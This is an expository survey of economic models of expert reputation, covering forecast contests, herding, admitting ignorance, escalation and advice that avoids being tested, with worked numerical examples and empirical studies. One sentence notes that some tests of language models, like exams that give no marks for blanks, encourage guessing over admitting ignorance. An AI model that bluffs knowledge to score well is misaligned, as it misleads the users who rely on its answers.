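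Consider a contestant forecasting a company's earnings. The prior estimate is 100, her evidence points to 120, and the two deserve equal weight, so her best estimate is 110. Her rivals have evidence of the same quality and report honestly, so their forecasts cluster toward 100. If the company earns 120, the prize will be split among only 22% as many winners as if it earns 110. She thinks 120 is 37% as likely as 110, so forecasting 120 gives her an expected prize 65% higher than forecasting 110 would. But if everyone reported their raw evidence for this reason, the forecasts would no longer cluster around 100, and she would do best to report 110.

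The equilibrium is somewhere between the two. Each forecaster reports a weighted average of her evidence and the prior mean. With a prior precision of 1, the weight on her evidence is

C = (√(t² + 4t) − t)/2,

which is always larger than the honest weight of t/(1 + t). If t is 1, she gives her evidence a weight of 0.62 instead of 0.5 and reports 112.4. The exaggeration is proportionally greatest when her evidence is poor.

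| Precision of the evidence, t | Honest weight on the evidence | Weight in the contest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

As private evidence becomes worthless, honest forecasters would all say 100, but contestants' forecasts spread out to match the prior distribution of earnings. Each contestant picks a number she has no particular reason to believe, because a popular number would earn her too little if it won. The spread is therefore not evidence of real disagreement.

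Contest forecasts contain all the forecasters' private information when that information is worth having. A client who knows the weight C can infer from a forecast of 112.4 that the evidence was 120. In the reputational equilibrium, he learns only that the evidence was above 100. Exaggeration can therefore be less harmful than the vagueness caused by a desire to look able, if the client knows how much to discount it.

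Most forecasters want both a good reputation and first place. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen (2013), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, combine the two motives by multiplying a reputational payoff and a contest payoff, each raised to a power that represents its weight. With a prior precision of 1, the distortions cancel when the ratio of the reputational weight to the contest weight is t/(2(1 + t)). If t is 1, the ratio is 0.25, so a forecaster who gives reputation a fifth of the total weight reports an honest 110. If she gives it a third, she reports about 107. Once she gives it half, there is no equilibrium in which forecasts rise steadily with the evidence, and her reports become vague again.

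So a forecaster may be honest only because two distortions happen to offset each other. If her employer tried to stop exaggeration by abolishing a prize for accuracy, her forecasts could become too conservative, or too vague to be of much use.

### What professional forecasters do

The theories have different implications for forecast errors. An honest forecast is uncorrelated with its error (the forecast minus the outcome), because if high forecasts were too high on average, the forecaster could have improved them by lowering them. The table shows what each theory implies for a forecaster whose evidence points to 120 and deserves the same weight as the prior.

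| The forecaster | Her report | Correlation between forecast and error |
|---|---|---|
| Reports her best estimate | 110 | None |
| Doesn't know her ability, and the client takes her at face value | 105 | Negative |
| Doesn't know her ability, and the client understands her incentive | "Above 100", which he reads as 105.6 | None |
| Knows her ability, and the client takes her at face value | About 115 | Positive |
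| Competes for a single prize | 112.4 | Positive |

Ottaviani and Sørensen report that most studies find a positive correlation. Batchelor and Dua, for example, found in 1992 that economic forecasters gave too little weight to forecasts that others had already published. The positive correlation supports explanations based on contests or on forecasters who know their own ability, and contradicts both versions of the model in which forecasters don't know their ability.

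Keane and Runkle doubted that these results were statistically significant, because forecasters tend to make the same mistakes. If an unexpected event hits the economy after a survey closes, everyone misses in the same direction, and fifty forecasts may contain little more information than one. Zitzewitz (2001) and Bernhardt and Kutsoati (2004) improved the method to deal with this problem and account for what was publicly known when each forecast came out. They still found exaggeration in earnings forecasts from I/B/E/S, a database of stock analysts' predictions. Ottaviani and Sørensen consider this clear evidence against herding by these analysts.

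Two later studies support them. An honest forecast should be too high half of the time, whether the analyst's information is better or worse than expected. Bernhardt and colleagues tested in 2006 whether analysts' forecasts met this standard. The contestant who reports 112.4 when she believes 110 will be too high about 63% of the time, and the analysts' forecasts overshot in the same way. Chen and Jiang reached a similar conclusion that year, using the consensus forecast as a measure of prior expectations.

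This overshooting differs from the bias of an analyst who wants clients to buy. Her forecasts would be too high on average, while a contestant's forecasts overshoot in both directions, so the errors average out.

The evidence on recommendations is different. Jegadeesh and Kim found in 2010 that share prices reacted more strongly to recommendations further from the consensus. If analysts are reluctant to stand out, they will do so only when they have strong evidence, which gives investors reason to take such recommendations seriously. Marinovic and colleagues count this result as evidence of herding and call the overall evidence on analysts mixed. Analysts may behave differently when they make recommendations than when they make forecasts. A recommendation has only a few possible values, so an analyst can't stand out by a small amount, and she can't be ranked by how close she came to an exact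 answer.

Some popular tests of herding don't distinguish between the theories. Honest forecasts vary less than outcomes because forecasters should discount noisy evidence, so the low variation that journalists often point out isn't a sign of herding in itself. Close agreement between forecasters doesn't prove that they are copying each other either, since they may have little private information. In *Business Week*'s annual surveys of US growth forecasts from 1972 to 2004, Ottaviani and Sørensen found somewhat more disagreement in years when the average forecast was less accurate. Each extra percentage point of error in the average went with an increase of about 0.1 points in the standard deviation of the forecasts, though this estimate is uncertain, with a standard error of 0.058.

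### Age and experience

In Prendergast and Stole's model, managers are bold when young and cautious when old. Avery and Chevalier suggested the opposite in 1999. In their account, young managers should be conservative because they know little about their own ability, while older managers should exaggerate because they have learned how good they are.

The field evidence fits Avery and Chevalier's prediction better. Lamont (2002) found that older economic forecasters tended to deviate more from the consensus. Chevalier and Ellison found that older mutual fund managers followed bolder investment strategies. Hong and colleagues (2000) and Clement and Tse (2005) found less herding among more experienced stock analysts. Other studies linked better past performance with less herding, as one would expect if a good record makes people more confident in their ability.

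But these patterns don't show that older forecasters exaggerate. The same difference would appear if young forecasters shaded toward the consensus and older ones reported honestly. Hong and colleagues also concluded that older analysts were less accurate because they issued their forecasts earlier, when less information was available. The results also don't refute Prendergast and Stole's model in the setting it describes. Their manager makes repeated decisions about the same project, whose true value never changes and never becomes known, while a macroeconomic forecaster predicts a new number each year and soon sees the result.

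A contest alone would not explain the effect of age, because the prize is equally attractive to everyone. Marinovic and colleagues' combined model can explain it if older forecasters care less about reputation. The contest would then have more influence on their forecasts, which would become bolder even if the forecasters had learned nothing about their own ability. This assumption would be consistent with Holmstrom's finding that career incentives weaken as the market learns about a manager and he has fewer years left to benefit.

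The effect of uncertainty is harder to explain with a contest theory. Olsen found more herding when conditions were more uncertain, and Krishnan, Lim and Zhou found more in longer-range forecasts. If private evidence is weaker in those cases, contestants should spread out, while honest forecasters and those who worry about looking ignorant would cluster around the prior.

### Strategy or overconfidence

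A forecaster may also exaggerate because she overestimates the quality of her evidence. Psychological research reviewed by Hermalin and Weisbach shows that people tend to put too much weight on new signals and too little on what they knew before. In the earnings example, the errors in the ordinary adviser's evidence have a standard deviation of 10. If she thinks it is 7.9, she will give her evidence a weight of 0.62 and report 112.4, as would a contestant who judges her evidence correctly. Her forecast will have the same positive correlation with its error as the contestant's.

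The tests on analysts' earnings forecasts show that analysts give their own information too much weight, but not whether they know they are doing so. This is a serious limitation of the field evidence. Clients may also overreact to news. If they do, a bold forecast that comes true will improve an adviser's reputation by more than it should, which could give her a strategic reason to exaggerate in addition to her own overconfidence.

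A forecaster's reaction to public news can rule out a general tendency to overreact as the explanation for her exaggerated forecasts. If she had that tendency, she should overreact to a central bank announcement as well as to her own research. Lim argued in 2002 that a forecaster who knows her ability and wants to show it has an incentive to underreact to new public information. But a forecaster who is overconfident only about her own research would also give the announcement too little weight, so underreaction doesn't prove that she is being strategic.

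A more direct test would remove the reward for standing out. Economists have run anonymous surveys since 1946, partly in the hope that forecasters will say what they really believe. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite Stark's 1997 analysis of one of these, the Survey of Professional Forecasters, as confirmation that its participants face incentives similar to those in surveys that publish names. One likely reason is that forecasters give the survey the same figures they sell to their clients, as Keane and Runkle pointed out. If so, hiding their names does little to remove the motive, and exaggeration in an anonymous survey could still be strategic.

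A client who only wants better predictions may not need to know why forecasts are exaggerated. If he has a long enough record of forecasts like the one of 112.4, he will find that outcomes differed from the prior mean by about 0.81 points for every point that the forecasts did, and he can discount new forecasts by that ratio. But he does need to know the cause if he wants to change the forecaster's behaviour. Without the prize, and with no reputation to protect, the contestant would go back to reporting 110, while the overconfident adviser would still report 112.4.

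## Why admitting ignorance costs reputation

An expert may have no evidence to report, either because she isn't good enough to find it or because nobody could find it. Backus and Little (2020), in *I Don't Know*, allow for both possibilities and ask when an expert who wants to look able will admit that she doesn't know.

In their main example, the head of an environmental agency must decide how strictly to regulate a chemical, and he asks a scientist whether it harms humans. In the model, an expert is good, meaning competent enough to find and understand the research, with probability pg, and bad otherwise. The question is answerable, meaning the research contains an answer, with probability pe. A good expert learns the truth if and only if the question is answerable, and a bad expert never learns anything. Each expert knows whether she is good, so a good expert who finds no answer can conclude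 that there isn't one, while a bad expert can't tell whether one exists.

The regulator chooses a level of strictness between 0, which is right for a harmless chemical, and 1, which is right for a harmful one. His loss is the square of the distance between his choice and the right level, as in the Brier score, so his best choice is his probability that the chemical is harmful. If harmful and harmless are equally likely beforehand and he gets no useful advice, he chooses 0.5 and loses 0.25. If half of all experts are good and 60% of questions are answerable, the expert knows the answer 30% of the time. If she always reports honestly, he loses nothing when she knows the answer and 0.25 when she doesn't, or 0.175 on average.

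Backus and Little prove that decisions are worse in any equilibrium where experts aren't honest. When ignorant experts pretend to know, the decision maker acts too decisively on their guesses. And because he realises that some claims are guesses, he acts too cautiously when an expert does know.

### What "I don't know" reveals

Suppose every expert is honest. Of every 100 experts, 50 are bad and never know the answer. Of the 50 good ones, 30 know it and 20 face an unanswerable question. So 70 experts say "I don't know", and 20 of them are good. An expert who says it therefore sees her reputation fall from 50% to 20/70, or about 29%. In general, her reputation after an honest admission is

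pg(1 − pe) / [pg(1 − pe) + 1 − pg].

When an expert admits ignorance, the regulator's estimate of the probability that the expert is good always falls below the prior, pg, because all bad experts are ignorant but only some good ones are. Exams that give no marks for a blank answer also encourage guessing, as do some tests of language models. An examiner can fix this by changing the marking scheme, but the regulator can't do the same because its opinion of an expert has to follow the evidence.

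If the client never checks experts' claims, experts who don't know the answer have a very strong incentive to guess. If every expert were honest, only good experts would claim to know, so the client would be certain that anyone who made a claim was good.

### Checking whether the claim was right

The regulator could wait to see whether the chemical turns out to be harmful. Backus and Little call this state validation. An expert who doesn't know the answer and guesses "harmful" has an even chance of being right. If she is right, she looks like a good expert who knew, and her reputation rises to 100%. If she is wrong, he learns that she didn't know. But she would have told him that anyway by admitting it, so her reputation falls to the same 29%. On average, guessing leaves her with

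0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.29 = 0.64,

which is more than twice what she gets for honesty. The same argument works for any values of pg and pe. A wrong guess costs no more than an admission and a right one earns more, so honesty can't be an equilibrium.

Under state validation, nobody admits ignorance if experts care only about reputation. In the example, experts who don't know say "harmful" and "harmless" equally often. A correct claim then raises an expert's reputation only to 62%, because some of those who got it right were guessing. When the regulator hears "harmful", he puts the probability of harm at 65%. His expected loss is 0.228, only a little lower than with no advice.

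This argument depends on how the regulator interprets a wrong claim. If every expert were honest, nobody would make one, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine what to infer from an event that should never happen. Backus and Little address this with what they call a Markov restriction, which requires experts with the same incentives to behave in the same way and the regulator to interpret even unexpected events on that assumption. Under state validation, a good expert with an unanswerable question is in the same position as a bad expert, because neither can do better than toss a coin. If they guess equally often, a wrong claim shows only that the expert didn't know.

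Without the restriction, he could treat a wrong claim as proof that the expert is bad. Guessing would then leave her with an average reputation of 50%, which is still more than the 29% she would get by admitting ignorance, so in this example she would guess with or without the restriction. But if 80% of experts were good, an admission would leave her with a reputation of 62%, and the threat of falling to zero would be enough to keep her honest.

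Backus and Little argue that this threat isn't credible, because the regulator has no reason to think that bad experts are more likely to guess. If experts differ slightly in how much they dislike lying, for reasons unrelated to ability, then good and bad experts who don't know the answer will guess equally often. Backus and Little accept that even a slight difference in incentives between the two groups could allow other equilibria, but think a theorist should have to say where the difference comes from.

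That is a reasonable demand of a model, but real evaluators may judge failed predictions too harshly, as they did in the experiment by Meloso and colleagues. Such harshness might deter some guessing, so the conclusion that checking outcomes never leads agents to admit ignorance is less certain than the more general point that lucky guesses improve their reputations.

### Checking whether the question had an answer

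A good expert can't guess an unknowable answer any better than a bad one can, but she knows that it is unknowable. The regulator can use this if he later learns whether the question was answerable, which Backus and Little call difficulty validation. For example, other scientists might tell him that the existing studies could not have answered it.

Suppose he learns whether the question was answerable but never finds out whether the chemical was harmful. A good expert who doesn't know the answer expects the check to show that nobody could have known. Pretending to know would expose her, so she admits her ignorance. A bad expert takes a risk whatever she says. If the question was unanswerable, the check exposes a guess but makes an admission look reasonable. If it was answerable, an admission shows that she is a bad expert, since a good one would have known, but a guess passes for knowledge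 even if it was wrong.

If everyone else were honest, an admission would leave a bad expert with an average reputation of 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%, and a guess would leave her with 0.6 × 1, or 60%. She would therefore guess. But as more bad experts guess, claims to know become less impressive and admissions become more impressive. In equilibrium, the two are equally attractive to her. If G is the probability that a bad expert guesses, this requires

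pe × pg/[pg + (1 − pg)G] = (1 − pe) × pg/[pg + (1 − pg)(1 − G)].

On the left is the chance that the question was answerable, multiplied by the reputation of someone who claimed to know the answer to such a question. On the right is the chance that it was unanswerable, multiplied by the reputation of someone who admitted ignorance about such a question. Solving for G gives

G = [pe − pg(1 − pe)]/(1 − pg),

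which is 0.4/0.5, or 80%. This agrees with Proposition 4 of the paper, which gives the probability that a bad expert admits ignorance as [1 − pe(1 + pg)]/(1 − pg), or 20%. A claim to know then leaves her with a reputation of 56% if the question was answerable, and an admission leaves her with 83% if it wasn't. Multiplied by their chances of 60% and 40%, both come to 33%.

Admitting ignorance is now a sign of competence. Good experts do it 40% of the time and bad experts only 20%, so a regulator who hears "I don't know" should raise his belief that the expert is good from 50% to 67%, even before he checks. Bad experts can't take full advantage of this because the check would expose them whenever the question was answerable.

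Backus and Little (2020), in *Supplemental Information for "I Don't Know"*, also consider a regulator who checks both the outcome and the question's difficulty. A bad expert's guess then succeeds only if the question was answerable and she happened to be right. With the same numbers, their payoffs imply that she guesses 40% of the time. The table compares the checks.

| What the regulator checks | Good experts who don't know | Bad experts | His expected loss |
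|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Give no useful advice | Give no useful advice | 0.250 |
| Whether the claim was right | Always guess | Always guess | 0.228 |
| Whether the question was answerable | Admit it | Guess 80% of the time | 0.218 |
| Both | Admit it | Guess 40% of the time | 0.205 |
| Nothing, if all experts were honest | Admit it | Admit it | 0.175 |

Even with both checks, he gets well under two thirds of the benefit that honest experts would give him.

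### Caring about the decision

The result for difficulty validation alone assumes that experts care at least slightly about the decision. If they cared only about reputation, and the regulator could find out whether the question was answerable but not whether the chemical was harmful, an expert who knew it was harmful would gain nothing by saying so rather than saying "harmless". Even a slight concern for the decision, for example because she might be exposed to the chemical herself, gives her a reason to tell the truth.

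As an exception, experts who know the answer may misreport it when one answer is very likely beforehand, few questions are answerable, and they care very little about the decision. If almost all chemicals are harmful, bad experts will mostly guess "harmful", so "harmless" may look slightly more impressive. An expert who knows that a chemical is harmful may then say that it is harmless.

A small concern for the decision does little to stop bad experts from guessing. Backus and Little measure this concern by γ, the weight an expert puts on the quality of the decision (one minus the regulator's loss), compared with a weight of 1 on reputation. With the numbers used above, full honesty requires a γ of at least 2.9 if the regulator checks nothing, 1.6 under difficulty validation and 1.4 under state validation. State validation therefore has a slight advantage if experts care a great deal about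 the decision. But if γ is below 1.4, no expert admits ignorance under state validation, while good experts still do under difficulty validation.

Difficulty validation can also make full honesty harder to achieve than it is with no check. Suppose that 90% of experts are good and 75% of questions are answerable. If everyone is honest and the regulator checks nothing, a bad expert who admits ignorance has a reputation of 69%, because most experts who don't know the answer are good. Under difficulty validation she can expect only 22.5%, because the question was probably answerable, in which case the check would expose her. Her expected reputation from guessing falls too, but only from 100% to 75%. To stay honest, she would therefore have to care more about the decision.

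The method also relies on some questions being impossible for everyone. If good experts can sometimes answer a hard question, claiming to know the answer no longer proves that an expert guessed, and the regulator has to check outcomes as well as difficulty. In another version of the model, ability and difficulty vary continuously and the regulator checks both difficulty and outcomes. If the two outcomes are equally likely, full honesty is possible only when at least 20% of questions are too hard for even the best expert. This minimum share rises toward 50% as one outcome becomes nearly certain.

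### When bad experts guess more

Under difficulty validation, bad experts guess more when more questions are answerable, because the check is less likely to expose a bad expert who guesses and more likely to expose one who admits ignorance. If half of all experts are good, bad experts never guess when a third or fewer of the questions are answerable, guess half the time when half are answerable, and always guess when two thirds or more are answerable.

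Bad experts' guesses can make the regulator's decisions worse even when good experts know more. When a third of questions are answerable, all experts are honest and the regulator's expected loss is 0.208. When half are answerable, good experts know the answer more often, but bad experts guess, which makes every claim less reliable and raises his expected loss to 0.219.

When a larger share of experts are good, there is less guessing overall because there are fewer bad experts. If 60% of questions are answerable, raising the share of good experts from 40% to 60% reduces bad experts' guesses from 44% to 36% of all reports. But each remaining bad expert guesses more often, 90% of the time instead of 73%. When there are few other guessers, neither claiming to know nor admitting ignorance looks very suspicious, so a bad expert chooses whichever is more likely to pass the check. If most questions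 are answerable, that is claiming to know. If only 40% are, it is admitting ignorance, and the same increase in good experts reduces each bad expert's guessing from 27% to 10%.

### Experiments on admitting ignorance

The closest experiments each cover a different part of this problem. Meloso and colleagues gave reporters a reputation to protect, but the reporters had to name a colour and couldn't say they didn't know.

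*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes experiments in which people could decline to answer. In one, the researchers analysed responses from 310 people in the United States to six questions. Some participants could consult an answer that a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, had produced earlier. The paper concludes that AI advice makes people less willing to say "I don't know", even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate. Nobody was deciding whether to hire these participants again, so the experiment doesn't test Backus and Little's explanation, but it does suggest that admissions of ignorance can become rarer for reasons unrelated to careers.

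A direct test would give people a reputation to protect and the option of admitting ignorance, and would vary whether the evaluator learned that a question was unanswerable.

### Simple advice as protection

An expert may also protect her reputation by telling the client less than she knows. Davies (2022), in *Why do experts give simple advice?*, considers an expert who can recommend an action to everyone or say when to take it. She might recommend a medical treatment to all patients, or only to those with a particular symptom. The treatment is right for half of patients. If she is competent, the symptom helps to predict which half; otherwise it is useless. Neither she nor the client knows whether she is competent, and both want the right decision.

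Suppose that conditional advice leads to the right decision 90% of the time if the adviser is competent and 50% if she isn't, and that the client thinks the two equally likely. Conditional advice is then right 70% of the time, while blanket advice is right 50% of the time. But blanket advice is equally accurate whoever gives it, so her reputation stays at 50% whether it is right or wrong. If she gives conditional advice, her reputation rises to 64% when it is right and falls to 17% when it is wrong.

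These changes average to zero, so an expert who values every point of reputation equally gives the better advice. She may not if she has more to lose from a fall than to gain from a rise. Suppose the client will keep her only if her reputation is at least 50%. Blanket advice guarantees her the job, while conditional advice gives her a 30% chance of losing it. If she values a right decision at 1 and the job at w, she gives conditional advice only when the expected gain from a better decision, 0.2, is at least the expected loss from losing the job, 0.3w. This requires w to be at most about 0.67, and a job could easily be worth more than that. Davies calculates that if an expert expects to advise ten more times and discounts each period by 5%, getting those later decisions right is worth about 7.6 times as much as getting the present one right.

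The client could remove the risk by keeping her whatever happens or by making it clear that he won't hire her again. In this example, he would have to set the required reputation either at 17% or lower, or above 64%. Either policy would get him the better advice, but he would no longer use the result to decide whom to employ.

Davies assumes that the client doesn't know which conditions might matter, so the client can't blame the expert for leaving one out. This assumption fits a new problem, such as COVID-19 early in the pandemic, better than one where the client can compare the expert's advice with public knowledge. The client must also be able to verify how useful a condition might be once the expert mentions it, so she can't overstate its value. Davies finds that experts who know their own competence also give conditional advice only when they have little reputation at stake.

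Experts in Backus and Little's model pretend to know things, while competent experts in Davies's model can look more ignorant than they are. They behave differently because the client draws different conclusions from an uninformative answer. In Backus and Little's example, saying "I don't know" lowers an expert's reputation from 50% to 29%, because an expert who knew the answer would have given it. In Davies's model, blanket advice leaves an expert's reputation at 50%, because competent and incompetent experts are equally likely to give it. By giving blanket advice, a competent expert avoids a test of her competence, just as Holmstrom's manager did when he chose not to invest.

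## Why agents defend mistakes and avoid being tested

An agent who has committed to an answer may privately discover that it was wrong. Suppose a manager has to choose between two projects. Her first signal points to the right one 90% of the time if she is good and 50% if she is bad, and half of all managers are good. Some months after choosing, she learns that her choice was a mistake, and nobody else knows.

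Of every 100 managers, 30 choose the wrong project, and only 5 of those are good. If she cancels the project, she reveals her error and her reputation falls from 50% to 5/30, or 17%. She could instead say nothing and carry on. Suppose the right project always succeeds and the wrong one has a 30% chance of succeeding by luck. If her employer takes persistence at face value, he assumes that managers who carry on chose correctly. A success then raises her reputation to 45/70, or 64%, while a failure exposes the error and leaves her at 17%. On average, persisting gives her

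0.3 × 0.64 + 0.7 × 0.17 = 0.31.

An employer who expects mistaken managers to persist will be less impressed by success. Of every 100 projects, he will see 79 succeed, including 9 that succeed by luck. Good managers run 46.5 of the 79, so after a success he now puts the chance that the manager is good at 59%. If a mistaken manager persists, his estimate for her will average 29%. If she cancels, it will be only 17%, because only a manager who chose wrongly has any reason to cancel. She therefore carries on, even though her employer knows that mistaken managers do this. His estimates of ability are right on average, but he pays for projects that should have stopped. If a project gains 1 when it succeeds and loses 1 when it fails, each mistaken project that continues costs him 0.4 on average.

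In 1989, Chandra Kanodia, Robert Bushman and John Dickhaut used this kind of reasoning to explain escalation, the practice of putting more resources into a failing course of action. They argued that escalation can be rational for a manager who has private bad news, because dropping the project would show that his original information was poor. If his employer were certain to learn of the mistake anyway, he would have nothing to gain by continuing. People often blame escalation instead on an irrational attachment to money already spent.

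### When changing one's mind looks good

In the example, a reversal can only reveal a mistake, but a good agent may also be better at learning from new evidence, so a reversal could count in her favour. Li (2007), in *Changing One's Mind when the Facts Change*, studies a consultant who gives a client an initial report and a final report on whether a project will be profitable. The client later learns the truth. The consultant knows whether she is smart or mediocre, and her second signal is more accurate than her first.

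Suppose a smart consultant's first signal is right 60% of the time and her second 90%, while a mediocre consultant's signals are right 50% and 60% of the time. Half of all consultants are smart. If the client believes that both reports are honest, Bayes' rule gives these reputations:

| Initial report | Final report | Reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64% |
| Wrong | Right | 55% |
| Right | Wrong | 23% |
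| Wrong | Wrong | 17% |

A consultant who corrects a mistake ends up with a better reputation than the 50% she started with. If future pay is proportional to reputation, even a mediocre consultant whose two signals conflict does best to change her report. Her reputation then averages 42%, compared with 36% if she repeats her first report.

Li shows that mediocre consultants become more stubborn when pay rises steeply with reputation. Pay could rise this way if a wrong decision would be so expensive that the client would act only on the advice of someone very likely to be smart. Suppose future pay is zero until reputation reaches 60% and rises in proportion after that. At the reputations in the table, a mediocre consultant who changes her report earns nothing even if she is right, while one who sticks to her first report has a 40% chance of the highest reputation. With these numbers, mediocre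 consultants in equilibrium repeat their first report in about 22% of the cases where their signals conflict. Smart consultants always change theirs, because they are 86% sure that the second signal is right.

Before anyone knows the truth, changing a report is a slightly good sign about a consultant's ability. Smart consultants change their reports 42% of the time and mediocre ones 39% of the time, so a change raises a consultant's reputation to 52% and keeping the same report lowers it to 49%. In Prendergast and Stole's model, by contrast, admitting that an earlier investment was bad always hurts the agent's reputation.

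The opposite happens if mediocre consultants improve faster. Suppose a smart consultant's first signal is right 80% of the time and the second 85%, while a mediocre consultant's first is right 50% of the time and the second 75%. When the signals conflict, a smart consultant is only 59% sure that the second is right, while a mediocre one is 75% sure. Smart consultants have more reason to stick to their first reports, and mediocre ones copy them. Li finds that in this case the final report becomes useless to the client.

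The client could avoid the problem by asking only for a final report. The consultant would then report her second signal honestly, but the client would lose the information in her first. He can't recover it by asking for both signals at the end, because she could give her second signal twice and look consistent and accurate.

### Experiments on consistency

Falk and Zimmermann (2011), in *Preferences for Consistency*, tested whether evaluators reward people who stick to their answers. In one experiment, participants made repeated estimates. Evaluators then saw how two of them had behaved and chose one for a further estimation task. Participants with more consistent estimates were significantly more likely to be chosen. They seem to have expected this, because they were more consistent than a control group for whom consistency had no strategic value.

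A second experiment tested the effect of early commitment. Some participants gave an estimate before unexpectedly receiving valuable information about the answer, and could then revise their estimate freely. Their final answers were further from the new information than those of participants who had made no earlier estimate, and they earned less as a result.

Falk and Zimmermann consider whether people might also stick to an answer because they find it uncomfortable to contradict themselves or want to save the effort of thinking again. Neither reason explains why people in the first experiment became more consistent when someone was choosing between them. Both remain plausible in the second, where the comparison varied only whether people had committed themselves. *Consistency as a Signal of Skills* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2017) reports that consistency was associated with skill in the experiment,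 so the evaluators had some reason to value it.

Consistency is an even stronger signal of ability in the 2011 paper's model than in Li's. People of high ability know the right choice from the start and never need to change, so anyone who reverses must have low ability. Suppose half of all people have high ability, and someone of low ability gets a first signal that is right 60% of the time and a conflicting second signal that is right 70% of the time. She thinks there is a 39% chance that her first choice was right. Repeating it instead of switching lowers her chance of choosing correctly from 61% to 39%, but keeps her reputation at 50% instead of zero. She will repeat it if a perfect reputation is worth at least 0.43 times as much to her as the right choice.

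The two models differ on reversals because they rest on different assumptions about what good agents know at the start. A changed answer looks bad if any competent person should have known the right one immediately. But if even the best agents start out unsure, an evaluator who always punishes changes will discourage agents from using new evidence.

There is less evidence on whether more able people revise their positions more readily. Li cites a 1987 study in which Wicklund and Braun found that people who were more confident in their ability seemed less committed to their early positions. This is consistent with her model, though confidence isn't the same as ability.

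### Advice that prevents its own test

A manager who persists with a mistake hopes that luck will hide it. An adviser can sometimes do better by preventing anyone from finding out whether she was right. If she tells investors not to fund a start-up and they listen, they won't learn whether it would have succeeded. Similarly, an academic referee who recommends rejecting a paper can keep it too obscure for anyone to question his judgement.

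*Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction* (Camara and Dupuis, 2019) extends the two-signal model of reputational cheap talk to the case where the client sees the outcome only if the adviser recommends investing. An adviser whose signal is right 70% of the time can be honest at priors between 30% and 70% when the client always sees the outcome, but only between 50% and 70% in this case.

Suppose the start-up has a 40% prior chance of success, and a good signal raises the adviser's estimate to 61%. If investors trust her and she recommends the start-up, they will see the result, and she expects a reputation of 48%. If she advises against it, they will conclude that she saw a bad signal. Because a bad signal agrees with the pessimistic prior, they will think it was probably right, and her reputation will rise to 52%. She therefore advises against a company that she expects to succeed. Investors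 who understand this will ignore her, so the start-up can't get a credible endorsement from her even when she has good evidence for it. Camara and Dupuis call this a barrier to entry, because it affects new products with poor initial prospects but not established ones.

A better reputation can make the problem worse. Suppose some investors will fund the start-up, and so reveal how good it is, as long as the public belief in its success is at least 25%. If an adviser whose signal is right 65% of the time advises against it, that belief falls from 40% to 26%. People still invest, so her advice is tested anyway and she may as well be honest. If she is right 70% of the time, the belief falls to 22% and nobody invests. She can avoid being tested because people trust her advice enough to follow it. Camara and Dupuis call this the "guru effect". In this version of their model, it arises only when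 the prior and the investors' threshold are both below one half.

Competition can help here, although it made no difference in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model. Suppose the more accurate adviser has an equally accurate rival whom everyone believes to be honest. If one recommends the start-up and the other advises against it, public belief returns to 40% and people invest. An adviser with a good signal expects her rival to have one too, so she can no longer rely on hiding the result by advising against the start-up. Lying now gives her an average reputation of about 46%, compared with 48% for honesty. But competition can make advisers less informative if it takes both of them to discourage investment.

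Advisers can also avoid being tested by recommending against change. Liu and Sanyal (2011), in *When Second Opinions Hurt*, consider a government that asks an expert whether to begin a reform. If it keeps the status quo, it never learns whether the reform would have worked. Well-informed experts report what they know. Less informed experts, who know they are less informed, sometimes recommend the status quo despite evidence for reform, to avoid being found out.

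Now suppose the government receives a second opinion after it has begun the reform and can still cancel it. If it cancels, it won't know whether the first expert or the second opinion was wrong. Recommending a reform is then less risky for the weaker experts, so they do it more often. The government may be worse off as a result.

Suppose half of all experts know whether the reform will work, and the others are right 55% of the time. Success and failure are equally likely. Starting the reform costs 0.6. If it works, the government gains 1, and if it fails, the government loses another 0.5. The second opinion is always unfavourable if the reform is going to fail and is favourable 90% of the time if it is going to work. A weaker expert with favourable evidence recommends reform 59% of the time without a second opinion and 78% of the time with one. The second opinion helps the government avoid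 some failures, but the government also pays to start more reforms that it later cancels, and it cancels some that would have worked. Its expected gain falls from 0.059 to 0.055.

The loss in this example is small. Liu and Sanyal find that an accurate enough second opinion is worth having if the weaker experts are also fairly well informed. If the government could always learn whether the reform would have worked, every expert would report honestly and a second opinion could never hurt. Their result differs from Majumdar and Mukand's earlier result, in which the expert makes the decision himself and tends to persist with a reform after bad news. When somebody else can cancel the reform, a reversal protects the expert, whereas the manager at the start of this section had to expose her own mistake.

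The government knows what it hasn't seen and allows for it. Evaluators who rely on a simple score may not. Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, model an online seller who knows when a product is poor and can either admit it or claim that it is good. The platform records every honest admission but only those lies that buyers detect. If the seller is honest about a share h of poor products and buyers detect a share γ of the lies, the score settles at

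h / [h + γ(1 − h)].

A seller who is honest 60% of the time and whose lies have a 25% chance of detection gets a score of 86%. In the long run, sellers gain from managing their scores only because buyers take the scores at face value. If buyers knew the detection rate and corrected for it, the seller would do best to always be honest or always lie. This seller wants to look honest rather than competent, but a score based on an adviser's known mistakes would be inflated in the same way if some of her mistakes were never discovered.

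### When looking good drives clients away

*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) shows that the wish to look good can destroy the whole value of a relationship. In its main example, a car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, and only the mechanic can tell which. A good mechanic wants to do the right repair, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Customers see which repairs the mechanic has done before but never learn what those cars needed.

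Suppose the two problems are equally common. A customer gains 1 from the right repair and loses 2 from the wrong one, so a mechanic who does the same repair every time is worse than no mechanic. If good mechanics are honest, customers will come as long as the chance that the mechanic is bad is below two thirds. Suppose that chance starts at 10%. Every engine replacement doubles the odds that he is bad, so the first four raise the probability to 18%, 31%, 47% and 64%. A fifth would raise it to 78%, and he would lose all his customers.

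So at 64%, a good mechanic who cares enough about future business will do a tune-up even when the car needs an engine. Customers can work this out, and they have no use for a mechanic who always does tune-ups, so they stop coming at 64%. One more engine replacement at 47% would then end his business, so he will do only tune-ups there too, and customers will stay away. The same reasoning applies at 31%, 18% and finally 10%, so he never gets a customer.

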